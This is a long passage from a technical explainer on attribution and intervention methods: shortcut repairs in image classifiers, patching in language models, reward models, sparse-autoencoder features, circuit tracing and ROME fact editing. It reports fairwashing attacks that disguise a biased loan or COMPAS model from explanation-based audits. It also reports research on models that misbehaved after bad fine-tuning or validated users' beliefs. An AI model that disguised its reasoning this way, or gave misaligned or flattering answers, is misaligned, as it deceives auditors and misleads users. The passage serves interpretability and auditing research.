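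A more serious problem is that neither test set measures reliance on patches well. AUC depends only on how the network ranks the images. If a patch simply lowers the malignancy score, its absence doesn't affect how images without patches rank against each other, so a network that relies heavily on patches can still rank those images well. On the full test set, relying on patches even helps, because every patched lesion is benign. The standard network's AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.93 when the patched images were included. But the network that had never seen a patch in training improved nearly as much, from 0.88 to 0.93, so something other than reliance on patches must explain most of the rise.

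The dataset has no images of the dangerous case, a malignant lesion with a patch beside it. A direct test would paste patches onto photographs of malignant lesions and count how many predictions change to benign, as Adebayo and colleagues did with hospital tags to calculate a spurious score. Rieger and colleagues instead compared Grad-CAM maps, which assigned less importance to patches after the repair. This is some evidence of a change, since the training had penalised a different attribution score, but it does not measure whether patches still affect the predictions.

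Their experiments with planted shortcuts are more informative, because the test data broke the link between the shortcut and the label. In one, "he" appeared only in negative film reviews in training, and "she" only in positive ones. CDEP raised accuracy on test reviews with these pronouns from 64.2% to 78.0%. In another, every digit had its own colour in training, and the colours were inverted in testing. No mask can separate a digit's colour from its shape, so the researchers penalised the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, which is better than the 10% expected from guessing but still low.

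### A tag with an identical copy

A low score for the shortcut may not mean that the network has stopped using the information. Consider a model with three inputs:

f = 0.5·signal + 0.25·tag + 0.25·copy

The signal is genuine evidence, the tag is a known shortcut, and the copy is another feature that always has the same value as the tag. In the skin photographs, the copy might be the lighting in a clinic that uses patches. With all inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, the gradient, occlusion, IG and interventional SHAP all give the scores (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

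Now a team penalises the tag's score. Because tag and copy are always equal, any weights a and b for them that add up to 0.5 give the same predictions on the data and therefore the same ordinary loss. Only the other terms of the loss distinguish these solutions. With a squared penalty λ₁a² on the tag and weight decay λ₂(a² + b²), the minimum along this line is at

a = 0.5·λ₂ / (λ₁ + 2λ₂)

Without a penalty, λ₁ is zero and a is 0.25, so weight decay alone explains the even split in the original model. Ross and colleagues used λ₁ = 1000 and λ₂ = 0.0001 in most of their experiments, and with those settings a would be about 0.00000005. Training moves the tag's weight to the copy, and the model becomes 0.5·signal + 0.5·copy.

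| Model | Scores (signal, tag, copy) | Output with all three present | Tag removed | Copy removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| After the penalty | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Intended repair | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The tag's score is now zero, but the model's predictions are unchanged on any data where the tag and its copy match. The score is correct, since the model ignores the tag, and even an intervention on the tag alone would suggest that the repair had worked. The fault appears only when someone changes the copy, to which the model is now twice as sensitive. If a second clinic has the same lighting but uses no patches, the penalised model will make larger errors there than the original did.

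Penalising the copy as well would solve the problem, but only if someone knows about the copy and can mark it. A mask drawn around patches does not include the lighting. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) claims more generally that such methods can behave counterintuitively, with significant effects on the overall influence of shortcuts.

### Explanations changed on purpose

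The shift from tag to copy is a simple example of how a dishonest developer could deliberately change a model's attribution scores without changing its predictions on real data. Adding any multiple of the difference between two equal inputs has this effect, as in the pump model 11x₁ − 10x₂.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, used this freedom to disguise a loan model. The model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It can then add 1000·(0.4·income − taxes), which is always zero, and get

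0.9·gender + 400.1·income − 1000·taxes

The decisions are the same, but a chart of the scores now shows two very large scores for financial features and a gender score too small to see. The disguise is easy to detect in this example because the gender score is still 0.9 and the two financial contributions almost cancel. An auditor who added those two contributions would get the original 0.1·income.

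Anders and colleagues proved a more general result. Suppose the data lie on a surface with d dimensions inside a space of D input features, where d is much smaller than D. Photographs are thought to be like this, since almost all combinations of pixel values look like noise. Training determines how the output changes along the surface but not in directions that leave it. For any classifier with bounded gradients and any target map, there is another classifier that agrees with the first everywhere on the surface and whose gradient map differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most d/D, once the scores are suitably scaled. Similar results hold for the gradient multiplied by the input and for one form of LRP.

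To build such classifiers in practice, they trained a copy g̃ of a network g with the loss

Σ | g(x) − g̃(x) |² + γ Σ | map of g̃ at x − target map |²

The copy's heat maps then showed the number 42 for every picture. Their similarity to the target (SSIM) was about 0.8, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The experiments used images of digits and clothing, and small colour photographs. The manipulation also worked for IG.

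Like the loss for repairing the skin classifier, this loss has one term that preserves the predictions and another that moves the explanation towards a target chosen by a person. A developer who uses an attribution penalty is not trying to deceive anyone, but training can reduce the penalty in the same way, by changing the function where there are no data.

Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of a gradient that lies along the directions in which the data vary. In the three-input example, this averages the scores of tag and copy. The original model and the penalised one both get (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which shows that the penalty did not repair the model. Driving the tag's projected score to zero would require a + b = 0, which would change the predictions. For images, the directions have to be estimated first, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for the small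 colour photographs.

LIME and SHAP do not use gradients, but they run the model on altered records that may look unlike real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this in the attack that Kumar and colleagues later cited. They trained a random forest to distinguish real records from altered ones and used it as a switch:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

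Here f is a biased model and ψ is a harmless one. COMPAS is a dataset of 6,172 defendants in Florida with scores for their risk of reoffending. On this dataset, f predicted high risk for every African-American defendant and low risk for everyone else, while ψ used an invented feature unrelated to race. The researchers report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race as important for any of the test cases. Comparing the decisions by race would still have exposed the bias.

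### The same report and different repairs

A correct score can also leave open which part of a system to repair. *What Moved the Alarm Score?* (Takada and Shingaki, 2026) gives an example from industrial monitoring, where software combines many measurements into one alarm score. In the paper's simulations, each variable responds to the variables upstream of it through a function and also has its own random disturbance. A fault can change either the function or the disturbance, but a Shapley report with one number per variable combines the two effects.

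Suppose a change in the disturbance of variable T raised the alarm score by 2.0, a change in T's function lowered it by 1.4, and a disturbance in variable D raised it by 0.9. The report gives T a score of 0.6 and D a score of 0.9, so an engineer repairs D. The alarm score is then still 0.6 above normal. Restoring T's disturbance instead would have left it 0.5 below normal.

In a second fault with the same report, T's function raised the alarm score by 2.0 and its disturbance lowered it by 1.4. Restoring the disturbance would now raise the score by another 1.4, so the engineer should block the inputs to T instead. No rule that uses only the report can choose correctly in both cases, so its balanced accuracy across such pairs is at most 50%.

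Takada and Shingaki generated 100 simulated problems with 20 variables each and created both faults for every problem. The table shows the average results for the first fault.

| | Function and disturbance reported separately | One number per variable |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to restore T's disturbance | 100% | 0% |
| Fall in alarm score after the repair | 1.93 | 0.84 |
| Alarm score relative to normal after the repair | −0.54 | 0.55 |
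| Alarm cleared | 100% | 0% |

The researchers chose effect sizes so that the combined report would always rank D first and repairing D would never be enough. The rates of 100% and 0% therefore follow from that choice and do not estimate how often engineers would be misled in a real plant. The simulation also used the true effects, which an engineer would have to estimate. It does prove that the ambiguity can occur even when the attribution is exact and the system is linear.

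Rieger and colleagues found a case in which the repair was to give race more importance, although giving it less seemed the obvious choice. They trained networks on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending and measured the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the network would have recommended for jail. This share was 47% for black defendants and 22% for white defendants. Hiding race from the network changed the shares only to 44% and 23%, because other features, such as age, are distributed differently in the two groups. When the researchers used CDEP to place more importance on race and its interactions with other features, the shares fell to 39% and 20%, with no loss of accuracy. The gap between the groups was 19 points, compared with 21 when race was hidden, so most of the gain was a lower error rate for both groups. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were five runs,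 with standard deviations of up to four points.

### Repairs to the data, the representation and the last layer

Other repairs constrain the network's predictions or the information that reaches its output, rather than its attribution scores. They require different things from the people who use them.

| Repair | What it changes | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution penalty | the loss | a mask of the irrelevant region |
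| Foreground-only training images | the data | a mask of the object |
| Counterfactual augmentation | the data | a program that makes altered images, and correct labels for them |
| Removing a direction | internal activations | examples with and without the shortcut |
| Group-robust training | the loss | a group label for each training image |
| Last-layer retraining | the final layer | a small balanced set with group labels |

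A group label records an image's class and whether the shortcut is present, so the skin photographs have four possible groups. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a rare group has little influence. Group-robust training, or Group DRO, minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, assumes that the network has already learned the useful features and refits only the final linear layer, using a small set of images in which the groups are balanced.

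These methods can stop the model from using the copy even if nobody knows it exists. Suppose a team retrains the three-input model on a set in which half the examples of each class have the tag. The tag then carries no information about the class, and neither does the copy, because it appears in the same examples. The best total weight for the two inputs is zero, and weight decay brings each weight to zero. If the copy matched the tag only most of the time, balancing the tag would leave some correlation between the copy and the class.

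Removing a direction works inside the network. Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), published in 2022 by a group that again included Anders, finds the shortcut's direction v in the activations h much as TCAV does, from examples with and without it. The projective version suppresses that component. In its simplest form, with v of length 1, it replaces h by

h − (v · h)v

If the three inputs were the activations, the tag and the copy would rise together, so v would be (0, 1, 1)/√2 and the projection would remove both. But the tagged and untagged examples must be comparable. If all the tagged examples are benign and the others are mixed, v will also contain part of the real signal, and the projection will remove that too. The network's weights don't need to change. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes repairs like this, which need no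 retraining, as particularly useful when access to the full training data is limited.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared attribution penalties directly with repairs to the data. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. Two of their methods used gradient maps. One penalised attribution outside the object, and the other matched the map to the object's outline. A third method trained the network on images showing only the object. All three used the same object mask.

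The repairs to the data raised accuracy on images with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, and the attribution penalties raised it by at most 1.6. The penalties improved agreement between the heat maps and the object masks by up to 14 points, more than the data repairs did. A team that judged the repairs by their heat maps would therefore have chosen the penalties, even though they raised accuracy less.

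Training on the object alone worked best for the coloured square and for backgrounds strongly linked to the class, because it erases everything outside the object, including any shortcut there. It helped less with the colour cast, which also covers the object, and the attribution penalties were more competitive there. A fourth method, which discouraged confident predictions when the object was missing, rarely helped, so changing the data does not always work.

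These gains are probably overestimates. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the test images with random shortcuts, and a team with only biased data would not have such images. Every method had the same advantage, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the size of the gains.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five repairs under harsher conditions, with little data and a shortcut almost perfectly correlated with the class in both the training and the validation images. The repairs were Group DRO, last-layer retraining, projective ClArC, a ClArC variant that penalises sensitivity to the shortcut's direction inside the network, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). CFKD alters training images to change the network's prediction and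 adds the altered images to the training data, so it needs no group labels.

CFKD improved performance on new data most consistently, and methods based on explanations generally did better than Group DRO and last-layer retraining. This does not necessarily contradict Dembinsky and colleagues, because CFKD also changes the training data. Bender led the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, so a comparison by an unconnected group would be valuable. Delzer and Bender also applied Group DRO to an already biased network, which may have put it at a disadvantage because teams normally use it from the start of training. Neither study included CDEP, Rieger and colleagues' loss, so how it compares with these repairs is still unknown.

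Delzer and Bender ran the methods that need group labels once with the true labels and once with labels derived from SpRAy, which sorts heat maps into groups. SpRAy struggled with complex features and with very small groups, which these repairs depend on. In the skin photographs, the group of malignant lesions with patches is empty, so group DRO has no loss to measure for it and last-layer retraining cannot balance the four groups. A team could leave out all patched images, as in the second row of Rieger and colleagues' results, or create the missing group by pasting patches onto malignant lesions.

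The same shortage makes it hard to decide how strong a repair should be. Ross and colleagues noted in 2017 that a validation set with the same shortcut as the training set is a poor guide, because a network that uses the shortcut scores well on it. They suggested increasing λ₁ until the penalty and the ordinary loss were about equal in size. Delzer and Bender found that choosing settings was unreliable when the validation set contained very few images from the rare groups. If it has only five malignant lesions with patches, for example, one image changes the measured accuracy for that group by 20 percentage points.

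## Attribution scores inside language models, checked by intervention

Some of the repairs above change a network's internal activations or its last layer, so engineers need to know which internal parts matter. Language model researchers often use attribution for this, scoring components inside the model instead of the words of the prompt. A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each word's information separately. Every component adds its output, a list of numbers, to a running total for each word, and the model predicts the next word from the final total. Anyone with access to the model can check the scores by intervention, overwriting these outputs while the model runs.

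### Activation patching and its cheap estimate

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another run and measures the change in output. A standard example uses the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". The researcher runs the model on this prompt and on a copy with a name swapped. A third run uses the first prompt again, but with one head's activation taken from the second run. Let M be the log-probability of "Mary", a the head's original activation and a + δ its activation in the other run. Then

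effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

A large drop means that, for this pair of prompts, the answer depended on the head's output. Testing each component takes a separate run, and even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, has 1,024 heads.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates all these effects together. One backward pass gives the slope of M with respect to every activation, and the estimate multiplies each slope by the change in that activation:

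estimate = ∇M(a) · δ

This estimate is exact if M follows a straight line from a to a + δ, but it can be badly wrong if M curves. Suppose M(a) = a² and the patch changes a from 1 to −1. The slope at 1 is 2 and the change is −2, so the estimate is −4. The true effect is (−1)² − 1² = 0, because M falls to 0 and then rises back to 1.

Taylor's formula adds a term for the curvature:

effect = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

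H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. For a² the second derivative is 2, so the new term is ½ × 2 × (−2)² = 4, and −4 + 4 gives the true effect of 0. The correction is exact here only because a² has no higher-order terms. With L(a) = a⁴ and the same patch, the first estimate is −8, the second-order term is 24 and the corrected estimate is 16, which is twice as far from the true effect of 0. Smaller steps reduce the error. If the researcher applies the formula from 1 to 0 and then from 0 to −1, the total is 2.

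### How far to trust the estimate

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured these errors in models with up to 9 billion parameters. They found that most of the curvature comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, not from the patched component. Correcting the estimate with only a neuron's own curvature made it worse, with an error above 750%. The correction they use therefore differentiates through the whole network a second time, which gives the product Hδ without computing the full matrix H.

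They also propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order term relative to the estimate:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M(a) · δ|

Curvature matters little when R is close to 0, but when R is around 1, the correction is about as large as the estimate and could change its sign. In the a² example, R is 4/4 = 1.

One head in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, detects repeated words, which helps with the "Mary" prompts. Its true effect of 0.77 was the seventh largest among 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated 0.17 and ranked it 27th. A researcher who kept only the top 20 heads would have missed it. The correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the warning threshold of 0.3.

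The correction reduced the median error by about 78 to 90% on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-1B, whether the patch came from a prompt with a random word, an unrelated prompt or zeros. The exception was one Pythia run with unusually large changes, where the reduction was 12%.

A median over all components includes many that have little effect, so the table shows the error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The tasks are completing the sentence with the right name and recalling a fact.

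| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

On the factual prompts, the estimates for the most important components were poor both before and after the correction. The one-step correction for Pythia-410M overshot, as it did for a⁴.

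Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the components that the reliability score flags. On GPT-2's name task, this kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. A stricter threshold on three other models reduced the median error by only 10 to 30%. The saving in computation is also puzzling, because R contains the same second-order term that the correction adds, so a researcher who has calculated R for every head already has every correction. Once there is a short list of doubtful heads, it would also be simpler to patch each one and measure the exact effect.

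The correction takes little compute for a large model only if one calculation covers many components. Zhang and Wang describe computing Hδ for all components together and taking each component's share from the result, but that share includes interactions with changes in the other components. For the model x₁x₂ with both inputs going from 0 to 1, x₁'s share of the second-order term is ½, although patching x₁ alone has no effect.

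### Contribution and necessity in reward models

Another kind of internal score measures how much a component adds directly to the output. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared this direct contribution with the effect of patching in two reward models. A reward model reads an answer and returns a number for its quality, and developers use these numbers to train chatbots. Apart from a final rescaling, the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final running total, so it divides exactly among the components:

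reward = w · (starting value) + Σ w · (output of each component) + constant

Nadaf took one pair of answers, one preferred and one rejected, for each of three qualities. He ran the model on each preferred answer and, for each of 64 components (the attention block and the MLP in all 32 layers), patched in the activations from the rejected answer. He then ranked the components by the size of their contribution and of their patching effect. The table gives the rank correlations.

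| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest direct contributions to the reward, with the final one contributing 5.6 points, but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP changed the reward by 30.3 points, though its direct contribution was unremarkable.

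A model with three components shows how two correct measurements can disagree like this. E outputs 1, A copies E, and B is a backup that outputs E − A, so B stays at 0 unless A fails. The model's output is A + B, which is 1.

| Component | Direct contribution | Fall in output when set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |

A supplies the whole output, but it isn't necessary because B takes over when A is removed. E adds nothing to the output directly, but A and B both depend on it. The direct contributions show where the output came from, but an intervention is needed to show which component was necessary for it.

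Nadaf likewise explains the reward models' results by later or parallel components compensating for a missing late MLP. This can't be the full explanation for the final MLP, because no component runs after it. The final MLP may instead have contributed about the same amount to both answers, in which case the patch replaced its output with something nearly equivalent. A near-zero effect would then not mean that this MLP is unnecessary.

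The experiment used one pair per quality, so it shows that the two rankings can disagree badly, but not how often they do. It also isn't evidence against attribution patching, because the gradient used in that method includes a component's effects on later components. In the three-component model, attribution patching gives A an effect of zero, which matches the result of the intervention.

### Tracing bad answers to learned features

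A single head or MLP often has many unrelated functions, so researchers also score smaller units learned by a second network. This network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), is trained to rebuild a model's activations, each from a few directions in a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called latents, correspond to a recognisable idea. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) scored latents at OpenAI to investigate why models sometimes gave bad answers.

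Their dictionaries typically have about two million latents, too many to remove one by one. They therefore estimated the effect of moving each latent to its average level:

scoreᵢ = −(g · dᵢ) × ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the latent's direction, a is the activation at one word of the prompt, and the baseline ā is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient g is the slope of the loss, and the loss is low when the model gives an answer a high probability. A latent gets a high score if it was more active than usual and made the answer more likely. The gradient alone would also pick out latents that could have produced the answer but were not active.

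Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled a good and a bad answer to the same prompt and subtracted one answer's attribution scores from the other's to isolate the bad behaviour. They used 35 pairs from a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and then misbehaved on other subjects, and 148 pairs from a second model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

They checked the 100 highest-scoring latents in each case by steering, or pushing the activations along a latent's direction while the model writes new answers. They pushed the faulty model away from each latent and a separate, normal model towards it, and GPT-5 graded the results. For comparison, they tested the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the faulty and normal models. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes how this older approach found latents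 for both misaligned and helpful personas that influenced behaviour. But the attribution list contained more latents that changed the behaviour than the comparison list, and the average change was larger.

The same latent ranked first in both cases. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it "provocative" because steering towards it produced aggressive and extreme language. It increased misalignment by 53% in one case and undesirable validation by 40% in the other, more than any other latent they tested.

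These experiments support using attribution to choose which latents to test, but they do not establish that a high-scoring latent caused the original bad answers. Steering applies a push that the researcher chooses and measures new answers, in some tests from a different model. Setting each of the 100 latents to its average level and recalculating the probability of the original answers would test the causal claim more directly. It would also show how accurate the attribution estimates are, which matters because Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that the approximation is poor where the output has levelled off. The smoke alarm's gradient was zero because its output had levelled off.

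### Attribution graphs and their perturbation checks

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic instead built a substitute model in which the contributions are linear. They trained a set of sparse features to reproduce the outputs of a language model's MLPs. For a given prompt, they fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on earlier ones, at their values in the original model. They did the same with the rescaling inside each layer and added correction terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce.

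The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The input to each feature is the sum of contributions from earlier features, words and correction terms, where

contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the words of the prompt to the output. Calculating the arrows doesn't require approximating a curve, but they describe the substitute model, and the original might reach the same answer in another way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original model and checked whether the effects matched the graph.

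For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, the last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the answer changed from 95 to 98. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, even though 6 + 6 ends in 2. The intervention confirmed that the paths were separate, but the new digit could not be reliably predicted from the graph.

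The researchers also removed the earlier feature in many pairs and measured the change in the later one. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. When the researchers made the same change in the substitute model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions score 1). The differences grew over further layers, and the sizes of the effects eventually diverged drastically. The graphs are therefore better evidence for short steps than for long chains.

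In the case studies, the researchers usually changed several related features together and used the range of layers where the effect was largest. Such interventions can confirm a general pattern more easily than they can test an individual arrow in a graph. The researchers also kept the attention patterns fixed during the interventions, so the checks, like the graphs, miss effects that work by changing those patterns. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to features that respond to text after "(B)". It did not explain how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step worked through attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later added explanations of the attention patterns to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025).

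The graphs also normally leave out inactive features. In the same research, Claude had "can't answer" features that familiar names switched off. If the model invents facts about a person because these features are off, the graph won't show the reason unless someone adds those features. Researchers outside Anthropic have since taken up the method. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, hosts replications and extensions by a group that includes EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

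### Choices that an intervention still requires

An intervention measures the model itself, so it can expose an error in a gradient, a baseline or a substitute model. The result still depends on the value that replaces the original activation. If an attention head outputs 5 on two prompts, swapping its activation between them changes nothing, but setting it to zero might ruin the answer. The swap shows that the head doesn't explain why the model responds differently to the two prompts, while a ruined answer would show that the answer depends on the head.

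Some replacement values also put the model in a state that no real prompt produces, like the pump running with its switch off. This may have happened with Skywork's first MLP. Patching it changed the reward by 30.3 points, but the average difference on helpfulness between preferred and rejected answers was only 6.4. The patch may have disrupted how the model processes the text instead of transferring what was worse about the rejected answer. Nadaf's software includes an optional check that flags patched activations far from those the model normally produces.

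Backup components are a reason to patch components together as well as separately. In the three-component model, setting only A to zero has no effect, but setting both A and B to zero removes the whole output. But the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and a backup may involve more than two heads.

A patch also measures an effect on only one prompt, or one pair of prompts, and the model may use different components on others. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found that no feature was active on all of them. A researcher who had studied only one of these prompts could have mistaken a context-specific feature for the model's general way of producing the word. Repeating the intervention on many prompts guards against this mistake, but a component that matters on all of them still may not be the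 best place to edit the model.

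## Editing a language model at the place a score points to

To change a fact in a language model, an engineer has to decide which weights to alter. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested an obvious choice, the layer where interventions show that the fact matters most. It found that the strength of a layer's effect was almost useless for predicting how well an edit there would work.

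### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

The scores they tested come from causal tracing, a form of activation patching that Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Their example is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, should complete with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs the model three times:

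1. The clean run uses the ordinary prompt and records every activation.
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. The restored run repeats the corrupted run but puts back one activation from the clean run, at one layer and one position in the text.

tracing effect = P("Seattle") in the restored run − P("Seattle") in the corrupted run

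In one case, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. An activation that brought it back to 0.462 would have recovered half the loss.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the output of MLPs in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only the attention output at the same position recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle-layer MLPs store facts by mapping a representation of a subject to its properties.

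If that is right, changing a single MLP should be enough to rewrite a fact. Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the MLP's second weight matrix W as a lookup table that turns a key (the subject) into a value (its properties). To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It finds the key k* by running the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and averaging the activations inside the chosen MLP.
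2. It searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes W so that the key k* produces the value v*:

new W = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how the model's keys usually vary. Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives exactly v*. If C is the identity matrix, the output for another key k changes by (k*·k)/(k*·k*) times the change for k*. A subject whose key is orthogonal to k* keeps its old value, while one whose key overlaps with k* by 10% gets a tenth of the change.

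Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts. After the edits, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the true one in essentially every case, and on 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, it preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before. Ordinary fine-tuning, or further training on the new statement, also inserted the facts but reduced that figure to 40.4%. ROME worked best at the end of the subject's name and in the middle layers, where the tracing effects were also largest. Meng and colleagues took this match to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts.

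### Comparing scores and edits one fact at a time

That match was between two averages. Suppose half of all facts have their largest tracing effect in layer 4 and half in layer 8, but edits work best in layer 6 for all of them. The average tracing effect could then be centred on layer 6, although no single fact has its largest effect there.

Hase and colleagues therefore made the comparison for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact they measured the tracing effects and made separate ROME edits at nine layers. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability p of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

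rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Edits to GPT-J are usually made in layers 4 to 9, but many of the facts had their largest tracing effects in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME could change those facts too. At ROME's default layer, layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

The researchers then fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in rewrite scores each quantity explained. They treated layer as a category, so the regression could estimate a typical score for each layer.

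| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer | 94.7% |
| Layer and tracing effect | 94.8% |

These figures need careful interpretation because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. The variation that the layer explains is probably mostly the difference between the last layer and the rest, and scores this high leave little variation for the tracing effect to predict. Even so, the tracing effect accounted for only about a fiftieth of the 5.3% that the layer left unexplained.

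Hase and colleagues also tested whether causal tracing was a better guide to other kinds of edit. The standard edit makes the model answer "Sweden" when prompted for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. They also tried erasing the answer "Spain", strengthening it, and replacing it with whatever the model had answered when noise was added to the subject. The fifth task, making the model answer "Spain" despite the noise, has little practical use but closely resembles causal tracing. They attempted all five tasks with ROME, with a related method that spreads the change over several layers, and with two versions of fine-tuning that limit how much the weights can change.

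The layer alone now explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2%. The relationship was strongest for the fifth task, but even there an engineer would have done better to always edit the same early-to-middle layer than to follow the tracing results. The results were similar for GPT-2 XL, another dataset and another way of locating facts. All the tests used short English prompts about simple facts, and neither model was large even in 2023.

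### Why an accurate score can point to the wrong place

Causal tracing measures each effect, whereas attribution patching estimates it, and Hase and colleagues do not dispute the measurements. They conclude that causal tracing shows where the activations carry information about a fact, not where changing the weights would best alter the model's answer.

They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from another. Suppose a model answers "Seattle" when the sum of its layers' contributions is positive and "Paris" when it is negative. Layer 17 contributes 4 and every other layer contributes 0. Restoring layer 17 in a corrupted run brings back "Seattle", and restoring layer 5 does nothing. But an edit that makes layer 5 contribute −10 changes the sum to −6, and the model answers "Paris". Layer 5 is therefore a good place to edit, even though its tracing effect is correctly zero.

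Real layers do not simply add up like this, since later layers depend on the output of earlier ones. Hase and colleagues note that swapping a model's layers badly damages it, which makes it surprising that edits work in so many of them. They leave the explanation to later work.

Overriding also leaves the old fact in place, since layer 17 still contributes 4 after the edit. That may not matter when correcting an outdated address, but it is a serious problem for unlearning, which aims to remove private or dangerous knowledge. A differently worded question or further training might bring that knowledge back.

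### Locating the lookup instead of the output

In the main reply to Hase and colleagues, *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues argued that methods like causal tracing find the wrong part of the mechanism. In their account, a model first looks up an athlete's sport while it processes the athlete's name, and later components extract the sport and put it in the form the prompt requires. Methods that score components by their effect on the output tend to select the extraction stage. An edit there can block one route to the answer but leave the sport available through other routes.

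To find the lookup stage, they trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers to assign 16 or 64 athletes to the wrong sport. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of weights in places chosen by causal tracing. The experiments used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

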